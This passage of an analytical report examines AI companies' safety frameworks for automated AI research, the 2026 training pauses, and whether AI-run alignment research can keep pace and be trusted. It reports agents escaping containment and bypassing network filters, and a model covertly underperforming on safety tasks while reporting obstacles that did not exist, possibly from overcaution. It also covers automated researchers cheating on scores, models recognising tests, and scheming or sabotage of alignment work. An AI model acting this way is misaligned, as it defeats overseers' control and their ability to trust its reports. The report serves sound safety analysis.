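| OpenAI: High | OpenAI's High standard | Possibly a report on misalignment safeguards | Can continue with that security |
| OpenAI: Critical | A Critical standard, which OpenAI had yet to specify in 2025 | Safeguards throughout development | Halts until OpenAI has specified the safeguards |
| Anthropic before February 2026: AI R&D-4 | Strong against thieves other than states | Affirmative case on misalignment | Only with safeguards in place |
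| Anthropic before February 2026: AI R&D-5 | Strong against states, at minimum | Affirmative case expected | Only with safeguards in place |
| Anthropic: version 3.4 | Research towards stronger security | Alignment assessments, central records, reviewed Risk Reports | Can continue |

None of these duties exempts safety research, and no company has to reserve a model that reaches the threshold for such research. OpenAI's 2023 framework said that a halt should not prevent safety-enhancing development, but the duties in the 2025 version include no such exception.

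Both gaps could do harm. A strict halt at Critical would also stop alignment researchers from training the model to behave better, while a company that has met its duties can put all of its new research capacity into capabilities. Carlsmith's window, in which AI is useful for safety and people can still contain it, does little good if companies use the AI for something else. A rule that reserved a model for safety research would be hard to enforce because safety and capabilities research overlap so much, but a company could at least promise safety research a share of its computing power, as OpenAI did in 2023.

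When OpenAI was moving its work to more secure systems in August 2026, it gave priority to safety and alignment research, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). This was a one-time decision, and OpenAI's framework does not require it to make the same choice again.

### If a rival has weaker safeguards

All three policies account for competitors who take fewer precautions. OpenAI can lower its safeguards in a category if it has "rigorously" confirmed that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

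Google can accept security below the recommended level if it at least matches what other developers apply to similar models. For misuse risks such as biological weapons, Google also considers whether other public models are just as capable and less well guarded, but it leaves this factor out for research automation. OpenAI starts with strict requirements and may loosen them. Anthropic works in the opposite direction, committing to less at first but promising to follow its recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

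The reasoning behind the loosening clauses works best for misuse. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, a second model that offers the same help adds little danger. With automated research, much of the danger comes from a model going wrong inside the company that built it, and a rival's carelessness doesn't reduce that danger. A second company accelerating also speeds up the whole field. Google's policy reflects this difference, at least for the safety case. OpenAI's clause covers self-improvement like any other category, but the condition about overall risk should rule out most uses of the clause for self-improvement if the company applies that condition strictly.

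OpenAI says it would stay more protective than the other developer to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", but this sets a very low floor. If safeguards could be scored out of 100, with OpenAI at 80 and a careless developer at 20, OpenAI could drop to 21 and still meet the condition. If every careful company had the same clause, they could all end up just above the most careless one.

Requiring OpenAI to confirm what the rival has done is a better protection. Automated research happens inside companies, where competitors can't see it. Even METR's investigation inside Anthropic left a wide margin of error, and no competitor would get that kind of access. So OpenAI could rarely use the clause honestly for self-improvement unless a rival published the evidence.

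The broader argument that others will automate research anyway has no such conditions, and it is as good a reason to continue past the threshold as to approach it. It may explain why a company takes part, but a company that accepts it at both points can't also claim that its own restraint makes the plan safe.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The danger is real, but Anthropic gave up the pledge in preparation for a situation that it conceded had "not yet arisen". A narrower change would have kept the pledge and listed the circumstances that would release Anthropic from it, such as good evidence that a less careful rival was about to overtake the company.

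Conditional promises can still do some good. When two companies have each promised to take precautions if the other does, they have a basis for negotiation, but neither will start if each waits until it is sure the other will act.

### What stopped training in 2026

OpenAI stopped parts of its training several times between July and September 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) recounts that in July its agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. It shut down a service used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development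 over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI imposed the next restriction under its Preparedness Framework. On 7 August it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It paused all internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, while the rest continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down development" until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. The framework uses the word "halt", which OpenAI seems to interpret as stopping only the activities that don't meet the new controls, rather than all work on the model. It could interpret its duty the same way if a model reached Critical for self-improvement.

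OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. It restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity and declared the safeguards sufficient for release, though it was still holding back some smaller experiments. The company wrote that the new security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

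Self-improvement played almost no part in these decisions. OpenAI did say that "rapid progress in our internal research", the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability had added urgency to its work on safeguards. But it cited no research-automation threshold, and it did not rate a released model High in that category until November.

Another pause began in late September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked the pause to incidents from the summer. Reuters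 then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

Anthropic also slowed some of its work. On 31 August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

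Each of these decisions followed a containment failure, signs of dangerous hacking ability, or a model going beyond what it was allowed to do. Neither company has said it paused because its models had become too good at research.

The pauses are still evidence that companies can restrain themselves despite competition, since OpenAI accepted delays to its most important model with competitors close behind. But engineers could work on most of the problems directly, by isolating a system or adding a monitor, and OpenAI could expect to resume within weeks. A company that stopped because research was accelerating might have to wait for advances in alignment without knowing when they would come.

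Stopping by then would also put a developer further behind its rivals than stopping earlier. During a two-week pause, a rival working at five times the 2024 pace would make as much progress as ten weeks of work produced in 2024. The incentive to continue therefore grows with the acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect.

### Where the computing power went

OpenAI published figures showing that a partial pause may slow a company down very little. In the week after the restrictions of 7 August, the computing power it gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The amount for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

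These percentages imply that before the restrictions, the other models used almost three times as much as Astra-class models. If Astra-class models used 100 units, the others used about 293. Astra-class use then fell by 59 units while use of the others rose by 50, so the total fell from 393 to 384, a little over 2%.

The restrictions were meant to keep a skilled hacker out of insecure systems, and they worked just as well if the chips were used for something else. They would be a poor way to slow research, because researchers moved to other models. OpenAI drew a similar lesson, writing that restricted computing power "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". The July shutdown, by contrast, sharply reduced computing power for reinforcement learning because it affected a service that OpenAI's training relied on more generally.

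The figures cover only one week and the workloads that OpenAI analysed, and they measure computing power rather than progress. Researchers might learn less about improving the strongest models from experiments on weaker ones. But they often test ideas at a small scale first, so some of the diverted work may still have helped Astra's successors. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the diverted work was safety research.

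How a company slows capabilities research affects the trade-off between restraint and benefit. Suppose it must hold that research to 40% of its possible speed so that safety research can keep pace. Restricting its best model might barely slow capabilities research, so the company would need to limit the total computing power that capabilities research receives. Giving the rest to alignment research would speed up that work. OpenAI wrote that discussions about the pace of AI should consider how best to use restricted computing power, but it did not propose an answer.

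### Slowing down together

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that a lasting slowdown requires coordination. Pachocki writes that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which is more than Anthropic's policy now promises, but he believes that "broader interventions are required". He favours strengthening alignment and monitoring as research becomes more automated, and finding ways to keep people involved. He also favours an agreement among companies to slow development until they have enough confidence in those measures.

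Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the company could make its models better at mathematical research but has chosen not to focus on it, because recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research seem more urgent. OpenAI is thus concentrating on the capability whose pace he wants the industry to control. If he is right that no company can stay at the frontier without doing so, OpenAI is unlikely to change its priorities unless an agreement also binds its competitors.

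Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

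A slowdown may depend on outside evaluators, though admitting them does not itself slow either company down. Anthropic's conditional commitments take effect only when it is confident about what its competitors are doing, and outside evaluators could give it that confidence. They would need to measure how much AI is speeding up each company's research, as METR did at Anthropic. OpenAI has asked its first groups to look at alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so its competitors would still not know how fast its research is moving.

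Some precautions need neither a pause nor an agreement. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, recommend four for companies where AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development:

- Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even after automating that work.
- They should be able to detect internal agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.
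- They should quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from automated research.
- They should prevent the theft of critical AI software if rapid autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible.

OpenAI's monitoring and Anthropic's planned central records would both help detect misuse. The companies' policies are weaker on informing governments. Google, for example, "aims" to share information if a model at a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, so Google itself decides whether its safeguards have already dealt with the risk.

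The recommendation to understand the details may be the most demanding, because companies automate research partly so that people don't have to follow every step. None of the three frameworks explicitly requires this understanding at the threshold. A company that followed the recommendation would have to slow its research whenever its staff could no longer keep up.

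## Whether safety research gains as much as capabilities research

The benefit premise is that automation will speed up safety research enough to keep pace with capabilities research. For that to happen, a company has to give safety research a large enough share of its automated labour, and that labour has to achieve about as much there as it does in capabilities research. Either condition could fail on its own. A company might reserve thousands of AI agents for alignment but find few useful tasks for them, or it might have agents that excel at alignment research but assign nearly all of them to its next product.

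### Separating safety from capabilities

Pachocki writes that OpenAI's concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has been "very intertwined" with general AI progress. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, an alignment method that was also "key to training early AI assistants". If most alignment research is like this, the agents a company reserves for safety research will also speed up capabilities research.

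Safety research also depends on capabilities research, since researchers could not monitor a model's written reasoning until reasoning models existed. Later advances can weaken this method. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning separate from what it trains. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down. Some safety labour therefore only restores what safety researchers could do before.

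A company can still reserve resources for safety, just as a government can fund medical research and basic biology separately even though medical researchers depend on basic biology and contribute to it. An AI company can decide how many agents work on alignment, how much computing power they get, and who uses a new model first. Jan Wehner, an AI safety researcher, suggests that a company could apply each new model to safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities.

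Giving safety researchers a month's head start with each new model is a modest sacrifice when a generation of models takes about twenty weeks, as it did at OpenAI in 2024. At the pace that defines OpenAI's Critical level, a generation takes four weeks. Capabilities researchers would then always be working with the previous model, and the company would be under great pressure to shorten the delay.

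Reserving computing power is simpler because a company can measure it, but someone still has to decide what counts as safety research. A company could fill a 20% quota with human-feedback training that it needed for its product anyway. The quota would do more good if it covered only projects that the product teams would not fund, such as tests of whether a model hides its aims.

Jan Leike, then co-lead of OpenAI's Superalignment team, divided the work differently in a 2023 AXRP interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He put implementing and running experiments in one group, and expected AI to get very good at those tasks whatever his team did. The other group included deciding which experiments would improve human oversight of AI, or how to make progress in understanding the inside of a model. He thought people who wanted alignment to advance faster than capabilities should work on automating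 the second group. On this view, the overlap between safety and capabilities research is partly an advantage, because commercial research pays for the tools both fields need and a company can spend its safety budget on the rest.

### How much effort goes to safety

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its documented workweeks on safety and alignment had risen by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase among its major research areas. The company had hired new people, and some existing researchers had moved into safety. Growth picked up after the Hugging Face break-in in July.

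This is a substantial change, but the growth rate doesn't measure safety's share of total research effort. If all other research stayed the same size, a 5% share in January would have grown to about 8.5% by September, and a 20% share to about 31%. Both September shares would be smaller if other research also grew.

The figure also counts people's time, although agents now do much of the work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), each OpenAI researcher was by then running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labour per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Human effort on safety grew by a factor of 1.77 over eight months, while agent labour per researcher grew far more in less time. Safety's share of agent labour therefore matters more than its share of staff, and the two could be quite different.

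Safety's share of automated research labour may depend on a small number of people. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day, at the prices the company charges customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. If the heaviest users mostly work on capabilities, safety teams with a fifth of the researchers could have far less than a fifth of the automated labour.

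Workweeks also measure effort rather than results. Growth sped up after a security failure, so some of the extra time may have gone into containing and monitoring existing models. That work is necessary, but it may contribute little to aligning the next model.

### Why capabilities research may speed up first

An AI agent assigned to make training faster can try a thousand changes, time each one and keep the best. Its developers can also train it to do this kind of research better by rewarding it for the time it saves. An agent assigned to make a model more honest has to measure the model's honesty, which is much harder than measuring training time.

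Wehner tried to predict the order in which ten areas of AI research would become ten times as fast. He rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors and took a weighted average. He gave a weight of 2.5 each to how clear the feedback is and how much progress depends on labour rather than computing power. Reliance on engineering rather than insight had a weight of 1.5, and the length of tasks had a weight of 1. Commercial incentives, the risk of sabotage by misaligned AI, and the amount of available data had weights of 0.5 or less.

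| Research area | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and act) | Capabilities | 7.35 |
| Efficiency of training and running models | Capabilities | 7.09 |
| Generating and selecting training data | Capabilities | 6.22 |
| Post-training methods | Capabilities | 6.21 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 5.93 |
| AI control (keeping possibly misaligned models from doing harm) | Safety | 5.78 |
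| Interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) | Safety | 5.53 |
| Pre-training algorithms | Capabilities | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people struggle to judge) | Safety | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.04 |

The capabilities areas average 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21. Wehner concludes that most capabilities research will speed up first, mainly because it has clearer feedback and relies more on engineering.

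Wehner's ratings support a more complicated explanation, because feedback and dependence on labour have equal weights and nearly cancel out. Capabilities research averages 7.5 for feedback, against 3.4 for safety research, but safety research averages 8.1 for dependence on labour, against 4.5 for capabilities research. Wehner thinks that safety researchers need less computing power, so extra workers would help them more. Most of the difference between the overall averages comes from factors with smaller weights, especially the need for insight, the risk of sabotage and commercial incentives. A company could change the last of these by paying for more safety research.

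Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take it lightly. He based his ratings on skimmed papers and AI-generated reports, then combined them with ratings from three chatbots. The results are sensitive to the weights, and he left out partial automation and the possibility that researchers will move between areas. His ranking also gives the order in which areas will speed up, but not the gaps between them. A lead of a few months for capabilities research over safety research would matter much less than a lead of several years.

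The assumption that AI will automate engineering first may also be wrong. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded more often at communication (69%) and analysis (58%) than at building research infrastructure (43%).

Lermen (2026) explains the feedback problem more fully in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*. He uses SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, to show how quickly models improve when researchers have a clear score. The best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Such scores can also mislead. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the test no longer measured coding ability well and that models had seen some of its problems during training.

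A company soon finds out if its coding model can't code, because users notice, but it could take much longer to find out that a model behaves well only during tests. Lermen cites an examination of Claude Mythos Preview's internal workings that found signs the model recognised a test in 29% of transcripts, although it mentioned this in only about 1%. An automated researcher trying to raise such a model's alignment score might only make it better at passing tests.

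Lermen adds that alignment researchers have to answer conceptual questions that capabilities researchers don't face, such as what it means for a system to be aligned and what it should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions. Researchers can't settle these questions with a score, because they need at least a provisional answer before they can design the score.

Lermen argues that safety research is at a disadvantage, but he does not measure how fast either field is moving. He accepts that some parts of alignment research have benchmarks, so the size of the disadvantage depends on how much of the field can be turned into problems with a score.

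### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests automated researchers on alignment problems that do have scores. The study, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, covers ten kinds of model misbehaviour, including deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy, which here means giving up a correct answer because the user believes something else.

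For each failure, four AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five automated researchers built on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, trying to correct the failure in a small, openly available model. In each round, an automated researcher chose a method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results. After another AI system approved the code, the researcher trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the five researchers shared what they had learned. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on questions from the benchmarks.

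The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A method that raises the model's score from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, closes half the gap. The researchers used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean. Unlike an ordinary average, this heavily penalises uneven results. A method that closes 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 4% on another averages 34%, but its geometric mean is 16%. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, its overall score is zero. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, college-level knowledge or following instructions.

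The automated researchers improved the scores for all ten failures. The top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The gains mostly persisted in simulated conversations of one to five turns and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Those conversations were not used to choose the methods, so the gains in them are good evidence that the models' behaviour had really changed.

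For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw how their ideas performed and so could not improve them. The automated researchers tried roughly 150 methods for each failure, and the highest of that many noisy scores will usually overstate somewhat how well its method works. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's other abilities, and a person who had seen that result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. Chen and colleagues also note that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

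A fairer test would give people the same chance to revise their methods, but it would be slow and expensive. The study paid its human researchers $150 an hour, while an automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips used for training. At those rates, five automated researchers working for 48 hours cost less than one person working for eight hours. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, AI searches for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

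The automated researchers did about equally well in 30 runs that began from one of the human ideas and in another 30 where they chose their own direction. This suggests that on problems with good benchmarks, a shortage of human ideas would not hold automated researchers back much. Human ideas may still have helped, since every run began with a survey of research that people had written.

In a further experiment, closer to what companies hope to do, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. This version had received some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. After training on the data, it scored 65% on simulated conversations covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The winning method used only about 2,400 examples. But Claude Sonnet 5 was optimising for this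 kind of test, and the ten failures are a small part of alignment. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the study's gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

The study is the best evidence here that automated labour can do useful alignment research, and it weakens any claim that alignment is uniformly hard to automate. But it also supports Lermen's point about scores, since the researchers chose these failures partly because people had already built ways to measure them. Even with good measurements, 2.4% of the automated researchers' attempts involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

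### Research that takes longer or has no score

Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities as the problems get harder. Their automated researchers could try many ideas because each needed only about 30 minutes of training. But some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each test took three days, five automated researchers would need 90 days to try 150 methods, and faster thinking would barely shorten that. Safety research might then lose the advantage that Wehner attributes to its lower dependence on computing power.

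The study suggests training AI to predict which experiments will work, so that automated researchers run only the most promising ones. It also proposes automatically building a test from a few examples of a newly discovered failure. Both methods would help with problems that someone has noticed. An automated researcher has nothing to optimise when a failure is rare or entirely new, though the study suggests that AI might learn to forecast such failures from earlier generations of models.

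There may never be a reliable way to score some alignment research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes important tasks that are loosely defined and hard for people to supervise.

Capabilities research has open-ended parts too. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A check on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. Two cases are too few to establish how often agents fail, but they show that agents can do all the engineering and still not produce research that experts accept. Since the questions were about AI research in general, this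 difficulty would slow capabilities research too. Safety research would fall behind only if more of it were open-ended.

Some pre-training researchers at OpenAI credited AI with help on the ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Infobae reports that researchers who work on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named. But so did those who work on post-training, which is mostly capabilities research, so the difference may have more to do with the particular teams than with safety.

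### A model that did less safety work

Safety research might also gain less if models put less effort into it. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, OpenAI reported on 4 November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra put less work into tasks that looked like safety research. Employees had noticed in August that it abandoned methods that were working and reported obstacles that did not exist. One employee's study of sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then advanced quickly after the employee switched to another model.

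OpenAI used pairs of coding tasks to test whether models perform as well on safety research as on capabilities research. The tasks in each pair had the same technical content, but the names, comments and documentation made one look like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, performed almost the same on both.

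Outright refusals explained little of the gap, which was still five percentage points after OpenAI excluded them. The gap almost disappeared when OpenAI also excluded every case where Astra's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger.

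OpenAI's simplest explanation is excessive caution. Safety researchers often ask for help with work that looks dangerous, such as training a model to evade its monitors, so a company that trains its models to avoid dangerous work may accidentally train them to avoid safety research. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was strategically obstructing the research, but could not rule out motives that the model did not write down.

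The problem may be fixable, since the gap disappeared when OpenAI subtracted the effect of one training dataset from the finished model. But this is not a normal way to train a model, and OpenAI has not established what caused the gap. Until a company fixes such a problem, it could give safety and capabilities researchers the same number of agents and still get less safety research than capabilities research. It would not notice this if it measured only how much labour each field received.

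### Five times the pace against twice the pace

Safety research could fall well behind if automation speeds it up less than capabilities research. Suppose automation makes capabilities research five times as fast and safety research twice as fast. In one year, capabilities researchers would do what used to take five years and safety researchers would do what used to take two, leaving safety research three years of work behind.

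The company could try to close the gap with more safety labour, but extra workers usually add less than the ones before them, partly because they duplicate each other's work. In Anthropic's study, 98% of the automated methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic approach. Suppose a field's output grows with the square root of its labour, so that four times the labour produces twice the output. To go from twice its old pace to five times, safety research would have to produce 2.5 times as much, which would take 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 times the labour.

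That increase only stops the gap from growing. To also recover the missing three years during the following year, safety researchers would have to do eight years of work in one, which is four times their previous output and would therefore require 16 times the labour.

A company can help safety research keep pace with capabilities research more easily by moving workers to safety than by hiring more, because moving them also slows capabilities research. Suppose automation has made capabilities research about five times as fast and safety research twice as fast, with 90 of every 100 agents working on capabilities and 10 on safety. If each field's output grows with the square root of its labour, moving 31 agents to safety slows capabilities research by about a fifth and doubles the speed of safety research. Both fields then run at about four times their pace before automation.

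| How output grows with labour | Safety labour needed to match a fivefold pace | Agents to move out of 90 | Pace of both fields after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 2.5 times | 12 | 4.3 times |
| With the square root | 6.25 times | 31 | 4.0 times |
| With the fourth root | 39 times | 71 | 3.4 times |

The answer depends heavily on how quickly the returns to labour diminish. If output grows with the fourth root of labour, duplication wastes so much effort that adding labour to safety alone would probably be hopeless, but moving agents from capabilities to safety still works. The starting split of 90 to 10 between capabilities and safety is invented, and a company that already gave safety a larger share would have fewer capabilities agents to move.

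The calculation also assumes that safety research is limited by a shortage of labour that agents can supply. If agents instead did half of the safety work instantly and people did the other half at the old speed, safety research would again run at twice its old pace, but another million agents would make no difference. To reach five times the old pace, the company would need 6.25 times as many people working on the human half, assuming that their output also grows with the square root of their number. Increasing their number by 77%, like the increase OpenAI reported, would raise the overall pace from 2 to about 2.7 times the old one. If the other half consisted of waiting for experiments, the company would need faster experiments, because more people or agents wouldn't help much.

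Better measurements could change this by letting agents do work that now requires humans. By the same arithmetic, automating 80% of safety research instead of half would make it five times as fast as it was before automation, without adding people. Building good benchmarks may therefore help more than adding agents to problems that already have benchmarks.

The model's least certain assumption is that each year of capabilities progress requires a year of safety research. If safety methods carry over well from one model to the next, a year of capabilities progress might need only five months of safety research, and a twofold speed-up would be almost enough. If more capable models are harder to align, or existing methods stop working on them, a year of progress could need more than a year of safety research. Reasoning monitors are becoming less reliable, which is a reason to expect that at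 least some methods will need replacing.

The speeds of five and two are also invented, and the actual difference today is probably smaller. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If Anthropic's safety research had sped up 1.5 times, it would fall another half a year behind each calendar year. Under the square-root assumption, closing that gap would take about 1.8 times the safety labour, compared with 6.25 times in the original example.

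## Whether alignment research done by an AI can be trusted

Even if safety research keeps pace with capabilities research, a company has to decide whether to believe the results its automated researchers hand over. The plan to rely on them looks circular:

1. Before a company puts a model at the research-automation threshold to work, it needs evidence that the model is safe to use. Google's framework asks for this evidence in a safety case.
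2. If the model might get around its safeguards, much of the evidence has to show that it is aligned.
3. Today's methods cannot show this reliably for very capable models.
4. The company expects automated researchers to develop better methods.
5. Models able to do that are at or near the threshold themselves, so the company needs the evidence before it can rely on the researchers who are supposed to supply it.

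### Starting from a model that people can check

The reasoning is no longer circular if a weaker, better-understood model does the research on a stronger one, which Shah and colleagues call bootstrapping. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues give three requirements for this. People must first satisfy themselves that the initial model is not scheming, which means secretly pursuing an aim of its own. Before each new model starts work, people and the current model must find that the new one is unlikely to be scheming. Each model must also be close enough in ability to the next one to do the research that the next one requires.

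Carlsmith defends a plan of this kind in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* His intermediate goal is an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, which he thinks is much easier to build safely than a superintelligence. He is "cautiously optimistic" that people can reach this goal mainly through experiments like those they already run. He suggests that it might not require much new alignment theory, just as building an AI that automates physics might not require much new physics. But he accepts that deeper theoretical advances might be needed. If people needed a lot of AI help with those, the help would have to come from a less capable system, because otherwise they would need the automated researcher's help to build it safely in the first place.

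The plan is therefore coherent, but it depends on a chain of judgements. If each handover from one model to the next had an independent 5% chance of a serious undetected mistake, ten handovers would have about a 40% chance of at least one. A later model might find an earlier mistake, but a misaligned model would have no reason to report it. People would also have to check quickly, since new models could arrive every few weeks.

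Anthropic has already used an older model to check the training of a newer one. For the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 was given Anthropic's full training code and asked to rate each training environment from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage a model to seek power or pursue sweeping goals in the world. No score exceeded 18, though the check failed to run on a few environments. Anthropic used the ratings because it had no precise definition of a safely narrow task. They are some evidence that the environments are harmless, but only to the extent that Opus 4.5's judgement is good.

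### Judging the work and judging the worker

People can evaluate research by examining either the work itself or whoever produced it. Carlsmith calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation. A physicist can check the claims in a string theory textbook, while most other readers have to rely on the authors' reputations and on peer review.

Most real judgements combine the two. In one of his examples, a detective believes an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because few people could invent such a story. A superintelligence could, so the same story from one would be much weaker evidence.

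Reviewers usually assume that a human colleague is trying to do good work. A code review that catches honest mistakes may miss a bug that someone hid on purpose, but most companies can accept that risk because they have reason to trust their staff. They have less reason to trust an AI system, so they must either check its output more thoroughly or find out more about the system.

AI can help people check alignment research done by AI. It can split a long argument into parts that are easier to judge, or two AI systems can argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Carlsmith is unsure how well such methods can work. He doubts that a large group of people without training in physics could use them to assess new work in string theory. Checking this research is easier than supervising a superintelligence, though, because the research only has to match that of the best human experts.

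Researchers can study how an AI's behaviour carries over from work they can check to work they can't. They might train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones whose answers they know, and use the result to predict how it will do on problems they can't check. This method is unreliable if the model is scheming, because it could behave well in the study for reasons that would not apply later. The researchers would then need some way to see what the model is trying to do.

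### Experiments, theories and other sciences

Alignment research is easiest to check when it has a clear score, but other experiments can be checked too. For example, researchers have to interpret results to explain why a model misbehaves after training on insecure code, but they can catch a wrong interpretation by testing its predictions in another experiment.

Other questions can't be tested this way by the time someone needs the answer. An automated researcher might argue that a set of tests covers every important way in which a model could be misaligned. People can look for gaps in that argument, but the first clear evidence against it might be a catastrophe. Carlsmith calls this conceptual research and compares it to philosophy and to forecasting the distant future, where experts have long disagreed. Writing a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to decide what many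 different results show together.

He is more hopeful about experimental alignment research, which he considers about as easy to evaluate as physics or biology. In some ways it is easier, because researchers can run the same model thousands of times and look inside it. The study by Chen and colleagues, in which automated researchers corrected ten measurable failures, is an example of this more checkable research.

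Carlsmith is also somewhat reassured that capabilities research has similar problems. An agent that cheats on a coding task or tells researchers what they want to hear will waste a company's training runs and slow its capabilities research, so companies have a strong commercial reason to fix these failures.

He thinks this reassurance has limits. A company can retry a failed training run, but it might not get a second chance after a mistake in a safety case. Techniques for checking AI-written biology might arrive too late to help if companies automate AI research first. The comparison also assumes that the AI is not scheming. A scheming AI could do excellent capabilities research and sabotage only the alignment work.

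Researchers could make conceptual research easier to check by practising on questions with known answers. They could keep recent results in a specialised field out of a model's training data, then see whether non-specialists can reproduce the results with the model's help. They could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and measure how many more errors reviewers find with AI assistance. Automated researchers could run a great many of these experiments, but someone would still have to judge whether success on questions with known answers carries over to questions without them.

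### How much people would have to check

*Automation collapse*, an essay from the safety cases team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, considers four ways of dividing the work:

- People design the method for making AI safe, and AI fills in details.
- AI designs the method, and people check only how the resulting models do on tests.
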